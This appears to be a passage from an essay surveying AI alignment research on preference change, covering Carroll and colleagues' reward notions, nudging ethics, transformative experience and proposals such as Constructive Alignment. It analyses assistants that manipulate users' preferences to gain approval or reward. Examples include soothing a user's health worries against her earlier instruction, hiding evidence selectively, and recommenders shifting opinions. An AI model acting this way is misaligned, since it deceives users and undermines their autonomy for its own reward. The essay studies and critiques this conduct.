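| Constrained real-time reward | hers in that round, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | no | often permits only inaction |
| Privileged reward | one set that the developer declares correct | depends on the set | somebody has to choose the set |
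| ParetoUD | every set she could come to have | no | one dissenting set can block help |

Real-time and final reward both count approval that the assistant itself has produced. Real-time reward can even favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. Suppose someone rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and being influenced raises these ratings to 25 and 20. Either way, she prefers being left alone. But over ten rounds, influencing her in the first nine gives a total reward of 185, while leaving her alone throughout gives 50, because she rates everything higher once she has changed. Adding up the ratings assumes that a point means the same before and after the change, and she has not agreed to that assumption at either time.

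One reason to use final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the standard way of training language models on human feedback, in which raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can then be rated highly because it flatters the rater or hides information.

The next four notions in the table are meant to remove the gain from changing Alice's preferences. Initial reward and natural shifts reward fix the preferences used for scoring, but as Derek's example showed, acting on those preferences can still turn a person into someone who hates the result. Constrained real-time reward prevents this by forbidding any change to how her preferences would have developed anyway. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets this constraint is to do nothing.

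Myopic reward also has a practical problem, because a developer may not know whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by how it was predicted to affect watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead if the company keeps retraining it on the results of its own choices and its predictions are accurate enough.

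A developer who uses privileged reward openly chooses which preferences count, for example by scoring outcomes for Alice according to what she would want if she were calm and fully informed. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the developer has to guess them.

ParetoUD avoids choosing among the preferences a person could come to have. It permits a policy only if EU_θ is at least as high as it would be without the assistant for every such θ. Among the permitted policies, it selects one that no other improves on for some θ without doing worse for another. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, so the case is ambiguous. But in either case Taylor would prefer both careers to staying stuck, so the assistant can encourage either one. ParetoUD also forbids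 the assistant from soothing Alice, which seems right, but it forbids nudging Diana too.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either invites undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Their argument relies on counterexamples in very small models, so it doesn't rule out a ninth notion that does better. They are also fairly hopeful about practice, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count.

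### Earlier preferences as a veto

One position is that the assistant failed because the first Alice would have rejected what it did, and that her later approval proves little. Thaler and Sunstein proposed judging nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any, by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses an objection to this test from the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself, which is that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) imagines having one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it and tell you that it is amazing, but they are judging it as vampires.

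For life-changing choices, the test may not give an answer. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) points out that people might be happy whichever way they chose. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) notes that several critics see preferences that depend on the nudge as a serious obstacle to justifying nudges.

According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's own condition is that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this condition to policies with many rounds. The assistant's treatment of Alice fails it, and her case is especially strong because she foresaw the temptation and told the assistant to refuse. The economist Thomas Schelling described how people rely on others to enforce rules they have set for themselves, and an enforcer who talks someone out of their own rule fails in that role.

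Few users leave such instructions, however. The user whose opinion on rent caps is 0.3 opposes strict caps, but she may be glad to hear a good argument for them. Her opinion on rent caps is different from her preference about whether and how that opinion should change, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can't directly represent preferences about changing one's mind. If a developer treats every current opinion as an objection to changing it, the assistant can't teach users anything they didn't already want to believe.

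### Manipulation and open persuasion

Suppose two users' support for rent caps rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The assistant showed one of them a good study and hid the evidence against caps from the other. Their preferences changed identically, so a rule based only on those preferences must treat the two cases alike. People who think only the process matters consider this a decisive objection to such rules. In their view, the first user changed her mind and the second was wronged, whatever either user says later.

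The strongest argument for this view concerns autonomy. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, analyses nudges as features of an environment that enable people to decide by particular rules of thumb. The worry is that nudges undermine a person's ability to reason well, which is part of guiding oneself. Open persuasion, by contrast, gives her reasons she can examine and reject. But the boundary is hard to draw. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, observes that nearly everyone suspects that nudging offends against autonomy, but that explaining why has proved difficult. He offers an explanation, but grants that it doesn't by itself show which nudges are wrong.

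The process also affects how a developer should use changed feedback. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. If a change is legitimate, the developer should give later answers more weight, whereas random variation calls for a training method that tolerates noise. To choose between these remedies, the developer has to know why people's answers changed, which could not be determined from the choices in the kidney study.

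The process view is hard to apply to a learner that selects among honest answers. Each argument about rents may be accurate and open to challenge, while training on approval favours whichever arguments move users towards opinions that make them easier to please. A user can't allow for this selection among thousands of possible answers, as she could for a landlord's interests in an argument, because she doesn't know about it. Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts shifted attitudes, while people saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased, suggests that this isn't a remote possibility. The view is still defensible if the process includes the training as well as the conversation, but then nobody can judge the process from a transcript.

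### The case against holding people to old preferences

Paul's work on transformative experience supplies the main argument against treating every induced preference change as a failure, a view on which the safest assistant would keep its users as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes such an experience, for example falling in love for the first time, as one that teaches someone what it is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also changes her core preferences and goals. Her present preferences are a poor guide to whether to have the experience, because she doesn't know what it will be like or what she will care about afterwards.

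In *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Rushton quotes Paul's argument that living authentically partly means discovering the preferences that develop from one's own choices. On this view, the discovery has value even if the choice brings hardship. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul (2021) add that such changes limit what groups, as well as individuals, can plan. Tomašev and colleagues apply this to assistants. An assistant that anchors people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change.

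Pettigrew's 2019 theory of choice for changing selves offers a way to weigh the two sides. A person should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. For Alice, give her first preferences a weight of p and her later ones 1 − p. A week of soothing is then worth

−10 · p + 10 · (1 − p) = 10 − 20 · p

so soothing is right if her first preferences get less than half the weight. The formula makes the disagreement explicit but does not say what p should be. Carroll and colleagues also worry that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision could end up with an inconsistent plan, and they doubt that values produced by undue influence deserve the same standing as others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), raises a different problem, which is that dividing a life into separate selves ignores what makes it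 one person's life.

Paul and Pettigrew give good reasons not to treat the first Alice as the only judge, but both mainly address how a person should choose for herself. If Alice can't know whether she would welcome a transformation, her assistant's developer can't know either, and the developer profits if she welcomes it. Their arguments support leaving people free to change, but leave it doubtful that a company may choose how they change.

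### Whether preferences are the right target

Both Alices might be poor judges. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from a fable in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people unknowingly fit to their circumstances. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made the same point about deprived people, who may stop wanting what they have no chance of getting. An assistant that learned such a person's preferences and satisfied them perfectly would help to keep her deprived.

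Adapting to circumstances can be sensible, as when a runner with an injured knee comes to prefer swimming, so we can't discard every preference that circumstances have shaped. Nor can we treat a person's preferences before she met the assistant as an untouched baseline, because circumstances had already shaped them. The assistant is another possible source of adaptation, since a user may come to want whatever it is good at providing.

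Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone. When a person changes her mind because she has learned something, the assistant can aim for what she would want if better informed. This doesn't help when her values themselves change, because neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise criticises current training methods for treating preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as static and the same for everyone.

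Instead, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim certainty about what its user values, and when a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without deciding which is best. It leaves room for her values to change through reflection, exploration or even drift, but doesn't manipulate them. It also takes other people into account. They argue that this is closer to current practice than it sounds, because hired raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether it satisfies their own desires.

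By this standard, the assistant failed Alice by managing her worries when it should have helped her with them, and we can say so without deciding which Alice is the real one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the standard to negotiate it. But if assistants are shifting those people's opinions, including their opinions about assistants, the standard can drift too. Replacing preferences with agreed norms therefore doesn't end the feedback loop, but it makes the loop slower and more public. That is an improvement, because people can argue about a written norm.

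### Limits on the path a preference takes

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran draw on several of these positions. They think that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, and that alignment should govern the whole path that preferences take. They divide preferences into four layers, namely short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The assistant then tries to improve a person's wellbeing within five constraints:

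- Inner coherence limits the conflict between her layers of preference.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much she would reject the path when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence caps how far and how fast her preferences move from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids increasing the factual errors behind her preferences.
- Empowerment keeps her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

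Alice's case shows why one of these alone would not be enough. She endorses the result, so the assistant satisfies reflective endorsement, which has the same weakness as final reward. Soothing her may also increase her inner coherence, because reducing how much she values her health ends the conflict with wanting fast food. Epistemic integrity blocks this if the assistant persuaded her that accurate worries were wrong. If it only taught her to care less, the remaining protections are the limits on influence and the duty to keep her options open. The limits depend on the size of the cap and the choice of baseline, and the duty depends on how unsure the assistant is about what she wants.

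*Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD for its caution and allows different baselines in different settings. For a tutoring system, the baseline might be a human tutor. The paper accepts that a baseline without intervention is inadequate if a person is already on a path shaped by addiction or discrimination. It leaves the caps, baselines and measures open, so the framework doesn't settle Alice's case. But the framework requires developers to write down the choices that would settle it, and requires more of systems that have more influence.

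### Three outcomes for six people

We can apply these positions to the six evenly spaced people from the earlier examples, who end in clusters at 0.33 and 0.67 without an assistant. Of three assistants tried earlier, one led to convergence, one to a split and one to almost no change. The table compares how far each person's opinion ends from where it started, with and without an assistant.

| Assistant | Final opinions | Closer to their start than without it | Further from their start |
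|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, learns from everyone | all near 0.5 | nobody | all six |
| Shared, learns only from users in range | 0.25 and 0.77 | A, B, E and F | C and D |
| Personal, repeats each user's first opinion | 0.12, 0.24, 0.41, 0.59, 0.76 and 0.88 | all six | nobody |

If people could veto outcomes based on their earlier opinions, all six would reject convergence, and only the two moderates would reject the split, although it leaves the clusters further apart than they would otherwise have been. Nobody would object to keeping their opinion unchanged. A developer who used this test would therefore favour assistants that prevent agreement. The test assumes that people want to stay near their first opinions, but people who join a discussion often want the opposite. That seems a good reason not to assume that someone who holds an opinion would veto a change to it.

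On the process view, whether the assistant failed depends on how users reached their final opinions, not on what those opinions are. Convergence is acceptable if the assistant openly passed on good arguments, and so is a split if people heard the arguments and still disagreed. The personal assistants look worse on this view than in the table, because users who mistake an echo of their own opinion for an independent one are misled even though their opinions hardly change.

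People who oppose holding users to their old preferences object most to the personal assistants, particularly if circumstances have changed, because Tomašev and colleagues' model predicts that the user of a slow assistant will then fall behind the change. Pettigrew's weights don't address this objection if we apply them to opinions alone, because they then rank the outcomes the same way the veto does. Everyone agrees perfectly with her own final opinion in all three outcomes, so the outcomes differ only in how well they match her earlier opinions.

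All three designs fall short of the ideal of a good assistant. Rent control is a contested choice, so an assistant oversteps if it draws everyone to its own position, even if that position is the midpoint. An assistant that learns only from users who already find it agreeable neglects everyone else, and one that repeats a person's first opinion doesn't help her reflect. But the same three outcomes would be unobjectionable if they came from informed discussion. Like the process view, then, this standard depends on how the outcomes came about, but it has the advantage of also giving grounds to fault an assistant for failing to help.

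### Harm that no user reports

The personal assistants left every user closer to her starting opinion, but the average distance between two users was 0.37, compared with 0.20 without an assistant. The six would find it harder to agree on one rent policy, and none of them could have learned this from her own conversations.

A factual question gives a clearer case. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a bridge is safe, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right about 98% of the time. If everyone instead adopts the answer of one assistant that is right 70% of the time, each person becomes more accurate and has no reason to complain, but the majority is right only 70% of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes. With five such assistants whose errors were independent, each serving about a fifth of the voters, the majority would be right about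 84% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give other reasons for favouring many AI systems with different standards, but this is a further one, provided the systems don't all learn the same errors from similar data.

*Constructive Alignment* cites evidence of a similar trade-off in creative work, where access to generative AI improved individuals' work but made the group's work less diverse.

The voters want the bridge to be safe, so the assistant has made things worse by their own standards, and they would object if they saw the combined effect. That seems to be a failure. The case is weaker if the only loss is variety that observers value and users don't miss. The critic then needs another argument, for example that a uniform population will find it harder to notice a mistake later, or that people other than the users are harmed. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users would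 enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders would object.

A developer who applied any of the eight notions to one user at a time would miss the voters' problem. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to the changing preferences of a group, but somebody would then have to decide which of each member's preferences count and how to combine them across members. The developer of a shared assistant is mainly responsible for looking for the problem, because the developer can compare all its users.

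### Whether anyone has to intend the change

Nobody told Alice's assistant to weaken her concern for her health, and researchers disagree about whether such cases involve an incentive to influence people. Under one established definition, from Everitt and colleagues, an incentive exists only if controlling the person's preferences could help the system earn more reward. For Carroll and colleagues, an objective creates an incentive if all of its best policies change the person's preferences, even as a side effect. In their extreme example, a system rewarded only for acting at random might change people's preferences even though doing so wouldn't earn it more reward.

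The narrower definition helps engineers identify the drift that better optimisation will probably increase, but it is less useful for deciding whether something went wrong. The click-counting news recommender turned its reader against the car ban, and she has the same complaint whether or not the system gained from the change. Some researchers have designed systems to ignore their own effects on people's preferences, assuming that accidental effects are milder, but that assumption needs testing in each case.

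On Parmer's analysis, nudging doesn't require intent, because a feature of the environment can trigger a poor way of deciding even if no one put it there for that purpose. So the process view may not require intent either, although manipulation might seem to. A developer's intent matters more for blame. A company that never looked for drift is less culpable than one that aimed for it, but once a company has measured its assistant shifting users' preferences in ways they would reject, it can no longer call the effect an accident if it leaves the training unchanged.
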